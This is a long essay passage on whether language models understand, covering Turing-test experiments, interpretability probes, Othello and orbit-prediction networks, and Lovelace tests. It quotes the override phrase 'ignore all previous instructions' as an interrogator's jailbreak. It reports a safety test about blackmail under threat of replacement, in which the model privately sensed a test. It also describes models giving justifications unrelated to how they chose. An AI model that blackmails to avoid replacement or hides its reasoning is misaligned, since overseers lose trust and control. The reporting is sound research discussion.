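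GPT-4.5's result avoids the problem because its win rate was well above 50 per cent in both groups, which inattentive interrogators could not have produced. But if interrogators choose the machine 73 per cent of the time, the two witnesses are evidently distinguishable, and an interrogator who knew the pattern could reverse her verdict and be right nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people played as witnesses, one might win most games by being more expressive, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human.

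Turing's own criterion used a different baseline, the rate at which a man passes for a woman, and Jones and Bergen did not run that game. GPT-4.5 would meet the criterion unless men fooled interrogators more than 73 per cent of the time, which seems unlikely. Whether LLaMa would meet it depends on how often the men succeeded.

### More time

The median five-minute conversation had eight messages, so interrogators typically saw only about four replies from each witness. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study, with 205 Prolific workers and 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, which was just above chance. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

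ELIZA and LLaMa both did worse than they had in five-minute tests against Prolific workers, when they won 27 and 65 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because the groups were different people, but the drop is what one would expect if extra time helped interrogators a little. They still could not reliably find the human.

Temtsin and colleagues had reported the opposite result in 2025. They argued that no earlier experiment with a language model had followed Turing's instructions faithfully. Their own test had three players and no time limit, and they also ran the game between a man and a woman as a benchmark. All but one of the participants identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo. Jones and Bergen mention this study and one other as three-player tests in which people identified older models more than 90 per cent of the time.

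The choice of model and the instructions it received probably explain more of the disagreement between studies than the time limit does. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4-Turbo, won only 21 per cent of its five-minute games with a plain prompt, so a model of that generation could lose badly even in short games. A later study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), found that the machine passed without a time limit. Its games, in Finnish, took between 30 and 100 minutes, and its judges did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2.

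### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for a sonnet, set a chess problem and follow up on each answer. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly behaved like people who have just met. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50 per cent they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13 per cent they tested whether it knew about things like the weather or the game's interface. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. (One game could include several of these.)

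Dennett's confidence in short tests depended on interrogators asking hard questions, but few of these did. The most accurate ones typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its instructions. These tactics were rare, so they may have worked because they pushed the models away from ordinary conversation or because better interrogators thought of them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate talk about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training text is full of it. This goes against French's idea that interrogators could expose a machine by asking about things it had never lived through, at least for the experiences people write about most.

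Interrogators mostly gave reasons about manner, citing linguistic style in 27 per cent of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent. Many said only that they had a feeling. The most accurate verdicts relied on how a witness handled questions, or on what it didn't know. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know." By the 2020s, the good answers that showed understanding in Turing's oral examination could show that the candidate was a computer.

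This also explains some of ELIZA's wins. Many interrogators chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they thought an AI would, rather than because they trustingly found a mind in its questions, as the ELIZA effect would suggest. One called it sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. They were comparing the witnesses with their own idea of a chatbot, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, fitted that idea worse than GPT-4o did. The two had nearly the same win rate, although GPT-4o has far more knowledge.

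### Slang in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail the test in Finland, because models have less Finnish than English in their training text and Finns write quite differently in formal prose and in casual messages. In their version of the game, a judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the machine, and guessed which was which before asking another. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. In 36 games run in May 2026, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

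The study had no weaker machine as a control, so the even split might just mean that the judges were guessing. It also had only 33 games. The judges were right in 17 of them, or 52 per cent, with a sampling error of about 17 points either way, so judges able to find the human two times in three might have produced the same result.

The judges' reasons are better evidence that they were not guessing. In 23 rounds, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Two of those judgements were correct, fifteen were wrong and six were undecided. If the judges had guessed at random in the seventeen decided rounds, the chance of two or fewer correct answers would have been about 1 in 850. The rounds aren't fully independent, since some judges account for more than one, but the pattern is strong. The judges could tell the two styles apart but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference.

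In one round, the judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, because things don't always work out and that's fine. The other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning eighteen. The machine wrote the first answer, but the judge noticed its missing comma and slangy verb and decided that a person had written it.

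Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and better still when they relied on the known habits and limits of language models. In earlier games of this kind between people, language had been the best clue, because outsiders tend to get a group's way of speaking slightly wrong. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depends partly on what judges believe AI can do. They also mention a test among rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Sounding like a member of a group is a separate ability from having plausible experiences to report, and the Finnish judges gave most weight to how the players sounded, which was the less useful clue.

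The design helped the machine because the software told the model how long the human's answer was and asked for one of about the same length. This removed an accidental clue, but answer length may also give a machine away in real conversations.

### Reading and questioning

Judges can also try to spot a machine without questioning it. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and naming the main colour in a picture. In most tests, the judge saw a single response or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a person or a machine.

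An earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports that judges recognized human contributions to conversations as human 66 per cent of the time, but machine contributions as machine only 47 per cent of the time. The average is about 57 per cent, and guessing would give 50. To check that judges were paying attention, the researchers included trials with an obvious answer, which judges usually got right.

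They also trained a simple computer program to do the judging. Given just one sentence from a conversation, it recognized human sentences 65 per cent of the time and machine sentences 67 per cent of the time, while the human judges had seen the whole exchange. The program had learned from many more examples than the people had, and it did slightly worse than they did on conversations by AI systems that were not in its training data. Still, its success shows that text that fools people can contain traces of its origin, so "indistinguishable" in these experiments means only that the people judging could not tell the difference.

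Zhang and colleagues also ran a live game in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through a phone app. The judges identified the machine every time. The model sometimes gave itself away by replying that it was an artificial intelligence program and could not discuss a topic, and its replies differed from the human ones in length and timing. When the researchers replaced it with LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, the judges made some mistakes, though they did better in longer conversations. Live questioning therefore probably does help, which fits Shieber's view that asking the questions oneself is much better evidence than reading a transcript, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was identified partly because its developers had trained it not to pretend to be human.

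### Passing for one particular person

A machine that can pass as human may be unable to pass for a particular person the interrogator knows. In November 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with their Personal Imitation Game. The lead author gave the model Gemini 1.5 Pro a personality profile, a 2,400-word autobiography, notes on his writing style and a searchable archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of his chats. Twenty of his friends then took part, without knowing that a machine was playing. The players discussed an assigned problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

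When the machine and a friend both pretended to be the author, the interrogator chose the machine in seven games out of ten. When the machine played against the author himself, interrogators chose the author in thirteen games out of twenty. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. In ten games, the machine would have needed nine wins to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

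The design is closer to Turing's original game than most, because it includes a human impersonator whose success sets the baseline. In an earlier study with thirty other participants, human impersonators fooled people who knew the target in 13 games out of 30 (43 per cent). The machine fooled the author's friends in 7 out of 20 (35 per cent). These samples are far too small to settle whether the machine did as well as the human impersonators, but they show how hard the task is for people, since even friends did little better than chance.

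The comments afterwards are more informative than the scores. Some friends thought the machine overdid the author's style by using too many emojis, repeating the same greeting and saying "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. One friend insulted the machine and found it suspicious that it didn't respond, because the author would have pushed back. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may be partly to blame, since it told the model to stay on topic. Fourteen of the twenty friends said they had not suspected an AI.

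### What the persona prompt added

The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 per cent, without changing the network's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Whatever the model had learned about language, people or the world was the same under both prompts. The win rate therefore measures how well the model acts and how good a part it is given, as well as what it knows.

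Losing the Turing test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. If understanding means competence, GPT-4.5 understood nearly as much under one prompt as under the other, yet it lost most of its games under one and won most under the other. A knowledgeable person who spoke like an encyclopedia might also lose.

The model mattered as well as the prompt, since LLaMa won 56 per cent of its games with the same persona, while GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent. To answer unexpected questions in the character of a shy, slangy young person, a model has to understand the description of that character, in the sense of competence. Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks cannot win a three-player game, because the machine must seem more human than a real person in at least half of the games. This is less convincing, because if interrogators judge by style and the human witnesses don't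 know which style the interrogators expect, a surface feature can win the comparison, as colloquial Finnish did. Jones and Bergen suggest that their human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had received instructions to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

In 1951 Turing called it a form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically produced the intended result. A persona prompt looks like a case of this, because Jones and Bergen tried several prompts and kept the one that fooled people best. They reply that every machine needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. This reply is partly convincing. Developers coach a model to be polite and helpful for other purposes, and the persona prompt reverses some of that coaching. Turing's game also requires pretence. The man in the original version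 has to work out what a woman might say, and Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

But the man works out his own strategy, whereas Jones and Bergen gave the model one. When they told GPT-4.5 only to seem human, it usually failed. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The prompt supplied that judgement but no replies, so the makers did not compose the conversation as Block's programmers composed his tape. Jones and Bergen still deserve part of the credit for the model's disguise, because they coached it in tactics.

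Segersven and Henttonen tried to rely less on human coaching. They described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It wrote one telling the player to be a Finn aged 18 to 35, to seem ordinary rather than clever or helpful, to leave some sentences incomplete and to avoid lists. They used this prompt, adding only the instruction about length. So by 2026 a model could work out how to appear human, at least when asked directly. It may have learned some of this from published accounts of earlier tests, as a human player might.

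The prompt that ChatGPT wrote also allowed the player to forget details, change its mind slightly and answer evasively. The most troubling thing about such personas, whoever writes them, is that they make poor answers easier to excuse. ELIZA played a psychiatrist, who may answer any question with another. PARRY, a program from the 1970s, played a paranoid patient, who may refuse to explain himself. Eugene Goostman played a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, who could be expected to know little and to write imperfect English. An introverted teenager who replies "idk" to a question about a sonnet is believable, but the interrogator learns nothing from the reply about whether the witness understands the poem. Turing's oral examination worked because the witness had claimed to have written the sonnet and so had to defend it. An experimenter could put the machine under the same pressure by giving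 it the part of someone who ought to know the subject, such as a student of English literature, and choosing a real student as its rival.

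## What probes of language models show about understanding

An interrogator sees only a witness's typed replies, but much of the disagreement about the Turing test concerns how those replies are produced. Block called his lookup-table machine unintelligent because of how it found its replies, and Piantadosi and Hill hold that a model's concepts depend on how its internal states relate to one another. Researchers can examine those states directly because a language model is a program. They can record every number it computes to produce a reply, change some of the numbers and see how this affects the reply. They can also test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Neither method relies on a judge the machine might fool.

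### Reading a network's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns the results of the previous one into a new list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the human brain, which is also difficult to decode.

A probe is a much smaller program that researchers train to read one particular fact from the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model keeps track of tense. They run thousands of sentences through it, save the activations and label each sentence as past or present. The simplest probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation x by a weight w and adds up the results:

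score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A probe for tense computes a score from a language model's activations and answers "past" if the score is high enough. Training chooses the probe's weights that give the most correct answers. If the probe also gets new sentences right, the activations contain information about tense.

As van Duijn and colleagues explain, a successful probe can still mislead. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself, and the model may not use information that is plainly present in its activations. To check for the first problem, researchers train the same probe on an untrained network with random weights and compare the results. To check for the second, they alter the activations until the probe gives a different reading, then let the model continue. If the reading changes from past to present tense and the model starts writing in the present tense, the model was probably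 using the information.

### The Othello model

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) probed a network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the state of the board, which has to be worked out from the list of earlier moves.

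Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the same type as a language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of labels such as A4 and H6, and nothing in the data stated that there was a board or that C4 was next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it was not looking up stored games as Block's machine would.

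The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A more powerful type of probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, but about 26 per cent of the time on the untrained network. Since the powerful probe could not reconstruct the board from the untrained network's activations, the trained network, rather than the probe, had probably done most of the reconstruction.

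Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the network. They chose a position, picked one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the state they wanted:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x stands for the activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have drawn on unedited information. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network got an average of 0.12 moves wrong per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. If the edit had made no difference, the average would have been 2.68. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. These impossible positions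 are the most convincing part of the study, because the training data contained nothing like them, so the network could not have been recalling moves from similar games.

The powerful probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this doubt by showing that a linear probe could read the board from the same network. The probe had to look for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white. Editing the network's activations along these linear directions changed its predicted moves, as the earlier edits had. This coding makes sense because the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and that player changes after every turn. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting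 the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned very similar features of the board.

This is strong evidence of understanding in the sense of competence, though in a very small domain. The network had learned to work out what follows from a position, including positions that could never occur. In terms of the odds formula, a network without a representation of the board would hardly ever respond correctly to these edits, whereas a machine without much understanding might well get through five minutes of small talk.

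### Steps and plans that a model does not write down

English has no complete rule book like Othello's, so researchers usually probe a language model for one kind of fact at a time. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures, from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. In another study, researchers gave two small models stories about people with false beliefs. In a typical story, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and somebody moves it to a green one while he is away. Probes could separately detect what the character believed and what was true, and changing the activations changed the models' answers, even on kinds of question the probe had not been trained on. A follow-up with more models found that the probes' results for the character's belief shifted with changes in wording that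 should not have mattered.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced sequences of steps inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for the network from features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, and mapped how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out an intermediate step without writing it down. The map also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which looks like simple association, and the two routes operated together.

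Van Duijn and colleagues also studied how the model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and they report that features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing the planned word, or inserting a different one, changed the second line. A machine that predicts one token at a time can therefore prepare for a token several words away. Both studies are evidence about competence, and they counter the common argument that a program that only predicts the next word cannot reason or plan, but they cover only a few prompts in one model.

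### Turning activations into text

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a tool that produces a written account of whatever a set of activations contains. It consists of two copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives the activations for one token and writes a few paragraphs about them. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result as

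1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error from always guessing the average activations),

so that 0 means the text was no help and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

They used the tool on the same couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the tool's text mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", converted it back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's calculation. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". "Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the inserted plan overrode the rhyme it was supposed to serve. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

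The tool can also reveal things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. One of Anthropic's safety tests has Opus 4.6 read that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, to see whether it resorts to blackmail. In one example, the model declined to, and its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check such a reading against what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such readings became rarer when tests were made more realistic, and the readings generally did.

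The tool's paragraphs often make false claims about the text that the model has been reading, and further training does not reduce the rate of false claims. When Opus 4.6 read about Korean historical records, for instance, the tool named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme are more often right, as are claims that recur from one token to the next. The verbalizer might also have invented a private code that only the reconstructor can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the verbalizer's text, paraphrasing it and translating it into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information. But both halves of the tool are themselves language models, so its descriptions will not persuade someone who doubts that language models understand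 anything.

Together, these tools don't explain how a large model works. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its effort from seeking such an explanation to work that would help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Another of the team's tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through a calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version that finds unwritten steps more reliably, though they describe their results as preliminary.

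### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Researchers can look for understanding in a language model without examining its internal workings, by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understood the concept could answer all of them. If a machine can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it might answer the keystone questions correctly and still lack the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of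 Russian legend. Turing's oral examination has the same problem, because it assumes that a good answer shows the same thing in a machine as in a student.

Mancoridis and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. To see how common this was, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted, produce its own examples, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

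| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28 per cent |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

The published rate for judging examples is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing, which would be right half the time, scores 1. In another test, the researchers had a model produce an example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate conversation, whether the example was a good one. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in fewer than 2 per cent.

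The study's weak point is that it did not set people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues examined the models' failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them. This is plausible for rhymes but less plausible for the sunk cost fallacy, which many people can define and still fail to spot in a friend's account of a quarrel. The study took its examples of biases from similar accounts on Reddit. The results do show that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could use the concept. That failure of competence counts against crediting a model with understanding on the basis of one good explanation.

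These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do much better. Related tests give evidence about which weaknesses have lasted. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely one but 13 per cent of the time when it was unlikely. Reasoning models are much more accurate, though they still do better when the answer is a probable piece of text. Models that take images as well as text used to make mistakes about relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and a large study in 2026 found that many of the known problems with such models persist. Models trained on the name of a celebrity's parent often could not name the celebrity when asked about the parent, but they easily reversed the fact when it was in the prompt. This failure therefore came from how training stores facts, not from the models' grasp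 of the relationship.

The gap between explaining and doing also appeared in Chacón Sartori's experiments on compilers and training settings. He concludes that a machine deserves credit for understanding only if its explanations are coherent, match how the world works, and are what its actions are based on. The last condition is hard to establish from behaviour alone. van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which the correct option in every worked example was the first one. Models picked up the pattern and chose the first option, then justified their choice on other grounds. Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people do this too, so it does not set machines apart. But it means that a witness's explanation of a sonnet may have little to do with how it wrote the sonnet.

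### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into a long sequence of tokens and trained a network of about 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

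They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using the true force at 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system. Its predictions were poor. Next they trained it on more examples, from 10,000 solar systems. They took its predictions for five different samples and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each sample, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple program the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

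Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a smaller version of the problem. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that those ten numbers were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law, so this looks like another case of knowing a principle without applying it, although the test covered only five solar systems.

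Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found why the orbit network had missed the law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with a separate token for each, and the tokens carried no information about which bins were near each other. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a circular orbit looked like four smudges in its internal map, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on plain coordinates. They also added small random errors to the positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

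These networks predicted orbits well but still didn't represent force precisely. That changed when Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions a network had access to. The table shows how well linear probes could read the force and the shape of the ellipse, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

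With a hundred positions, the network did what Kepler did and fitted an ellipse. With two, it did something closer to what Newton did. A standard approximation shows why. If a planet was at r₀ and is now at r₁, its next position after a short time Δt is roughly

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only r₀ and r₁ has nothing left to work out except a, and so it has to learn how the pull of the sun varies with position. The result is more modest than Newton's law, because every orbit in this experiment had the same sun, and Liu and colleagues knew in advance which restriction would help. They did not edit the force inside the network to check that its predictions followed, as Li and colleagues had done with the Othello board.

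The networks that represented force were also worse at predicting orbits over long periods. Training rewarded only prediction, so it did not favor Newton's account over Kepler's in a network with a long memory. This limits what we can infer from a language model's success, because much of its training also rewards only prediction.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit in Othello. They trained networks further on small sets of arbitrary labels that depended only on the state of the board, then tested whether the networks gave the same label to different move sequences leading to the same position. A network that already predicted legal moves did no better than one with no earlier Othello training. Yet after much more training on a new question, such as which colour had more discs, the network with Othello experience got 96 per cent of the answers right and the one without it 75 per cent.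 The network does use something like a board to choose moves, as the edits showed, but it does not automatically rely on the board when it learns something new from a few examples, so its skill transfers less well than a human player's would.

The training data seem to explain much of this. van Duijn and colleagues report that an Othello network trained on random games passed tests of whether its picture of the game was coherent, whereas one trained on human championship games, which reach only some of the possible positions, did not. A network trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but it did badly once researchers introduced detours, and the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible roads. Most errors in such a map never show up on sensible routes. Human writing is more like the taxi rides than the random games, because people mostly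 write about what interests them.

### Whether inner structure is still only form

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz base a theory of machine understanding on findings about the internal workings of networks. They argue that language models develop structures that work like understanding in the sense of seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels of it. Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites the different ways something can appear, as a feature for Texas might respond to the state's name, its map and its nickname. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features through facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and tracks changes. Principled understanding replaces many memorized facts with a mechanism that produces them all, as when a child stops memorizing sums and learns to add.

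On this scheme, the Othello network arguably has state-of-the-world understanding, since it updates its board after every move. The orbit network lacks principled understanding of gravity. Beckmann and Queloz do not think that models understand as people do, because models tend to run several mechanisms in parallel, some of them crude. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is an example, and van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover a narrow range of numbers. The scheme is useful because it replaces a single yes-or-no question with several that researchers can test. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly argue that we should ask about each capacity separately and distinguish what a system can do from claims about what underlies it.

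A critic can accept all of these findings and still deny that they bear on meaning. Searle's man in the room could change the Othello network's activations by hand, see the predicted moves change and still not know that he was playing a game. Researchers find only numbers that affect other numbers inside a network, and on this view a richer pattern of numbers is still form without meaning.

The objection is least convincing for Othello, which, like Haugeland's game of jumping pegs, would be the same game whatever its pieces were. A position consists only of which squares belong to which player, so a network that tracks this captures everything that makes it a position in Othello. Texas, however, is more than a role in a structure. A feature that links Dallas to Austin has the right connections to other features, but a critic can still ask what ties all of them to a part of North America.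 A probe alone could not answer this, because it detects only what is inside the network.

Probes can still supply part of the case for understanding as aboutness. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about a thing only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The Othello edits show that the network has a state that carries information about the board and guides its moves. After an edit, the network predicts moves that would be legal on a board that differs from the real one, so it is natural to describe it as mistaken about where the discs are. Whether the state has the right function depends on its history, which researchers can study by following a network through training. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, as van Duijn and colleagues report, thinks the grounding question is empirical and that we should settle it by examining what models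 represent, not by thought experiments alone. She is right that such research can show how much a model's states resemble grounded ones. But in the Twin Earth example, identical models refer to different liquids, which suggests that examining everything inside a model will not settle the whole question.

The experiments on rhymes, orbits and board games provide no evidence about understanding as experience. The closest work tests whether a model can detect its own states. In a 2025 study by Lindsey, described by van Duijn and colleagues, researchers added the pattern of activations for writing in capital letters while a model was answering an unrelated question, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The result suggests that a model's report about itself can sometimes depend on what is happening inside it, unlike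 the Chinese for "Yes, I understand" that Searle's man hands out whether or not he understands. But a thermostat's display also depends on the thermostat's state, and there is no agreed way to measure whether it feels like anything to be a thermostat or a language model.

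## Whether machines now originate anything

Ada Lovelace's claim that a machine originates nothing concerns what machines produce, which is easier to examine than what they feel. She wrote that the Analytical Engine had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". For years the usual counterexample was a surprising move by a machine playing Go. In 2026, AI systems settled famous mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Whether those results count against Lovelace depends on what it takes to originate something, and some researchers have tried to define that precisely enough to test.

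### Tests named after Lovelace

In the view of Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, programmers who aim at the Turing test end up writing tricks, and the test itself encourages them. They proposed looking at whether a machine's designer can account for what it does. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

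1. It produces an output, such as a story.
2. The output comes from processes that the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fault.
3. The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The third condition expresses Lovelace's idea that a result belongs to the designer if she can trace it back to what she put in. But whether a machine passes depends on how much the explanation has to cover. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that no machine could pass, because anyone able to build it could explain its output, given enough time. Even for a machine that learns, the designer could work out which data had led to the result.

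If an output counts as original whenever a machine's developers can't give a useful explanation of it, nearly everything qualifies. A language model's developers can record every multiplication behind a shopping list, but they usually can't say why the model put eggs before milk, so the list would count as original. A network would also become less original as researchers got better at reading its activations, even if its output stayed the same. Yet we would still credit a composer with a melody if a neuroscientist explained exactly how the composer arrived at it.

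In Riedl's own test, which does not consider the designer, a human evaluator chooses a type of artifact and a set of constraints, and the machine must produce something that satisfies them. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's example is a love story that must include an alien kidnapping, a heroine who saves the world and a talking cat who assists her. The result need not be better than what an unskilled person could produce.

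To compare machines, each evaluator sets a challenge with one constraint, then one with two, and so on until the machine fails. The score is the average position of the first failure across evaluators. If a machine first fails on the fourth, sixth and eighth challenges from three evaluators, it scores (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but that mean is five, because the machine passed three, five and seven.

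Riedl says that the constraints make the test "Google-proof", and he is right. An evaluator who picks ten constraints, with 100 options for each, can choose from 100^10 = 10^20 combinations, far more than the number of stories people have ever written. His claim that the test also resists Chinese room arguments is weaker, since the man in Searle's room could write about a talking cat in Chinese if his rules were good enough. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes the test for requiring a great deal of human work.

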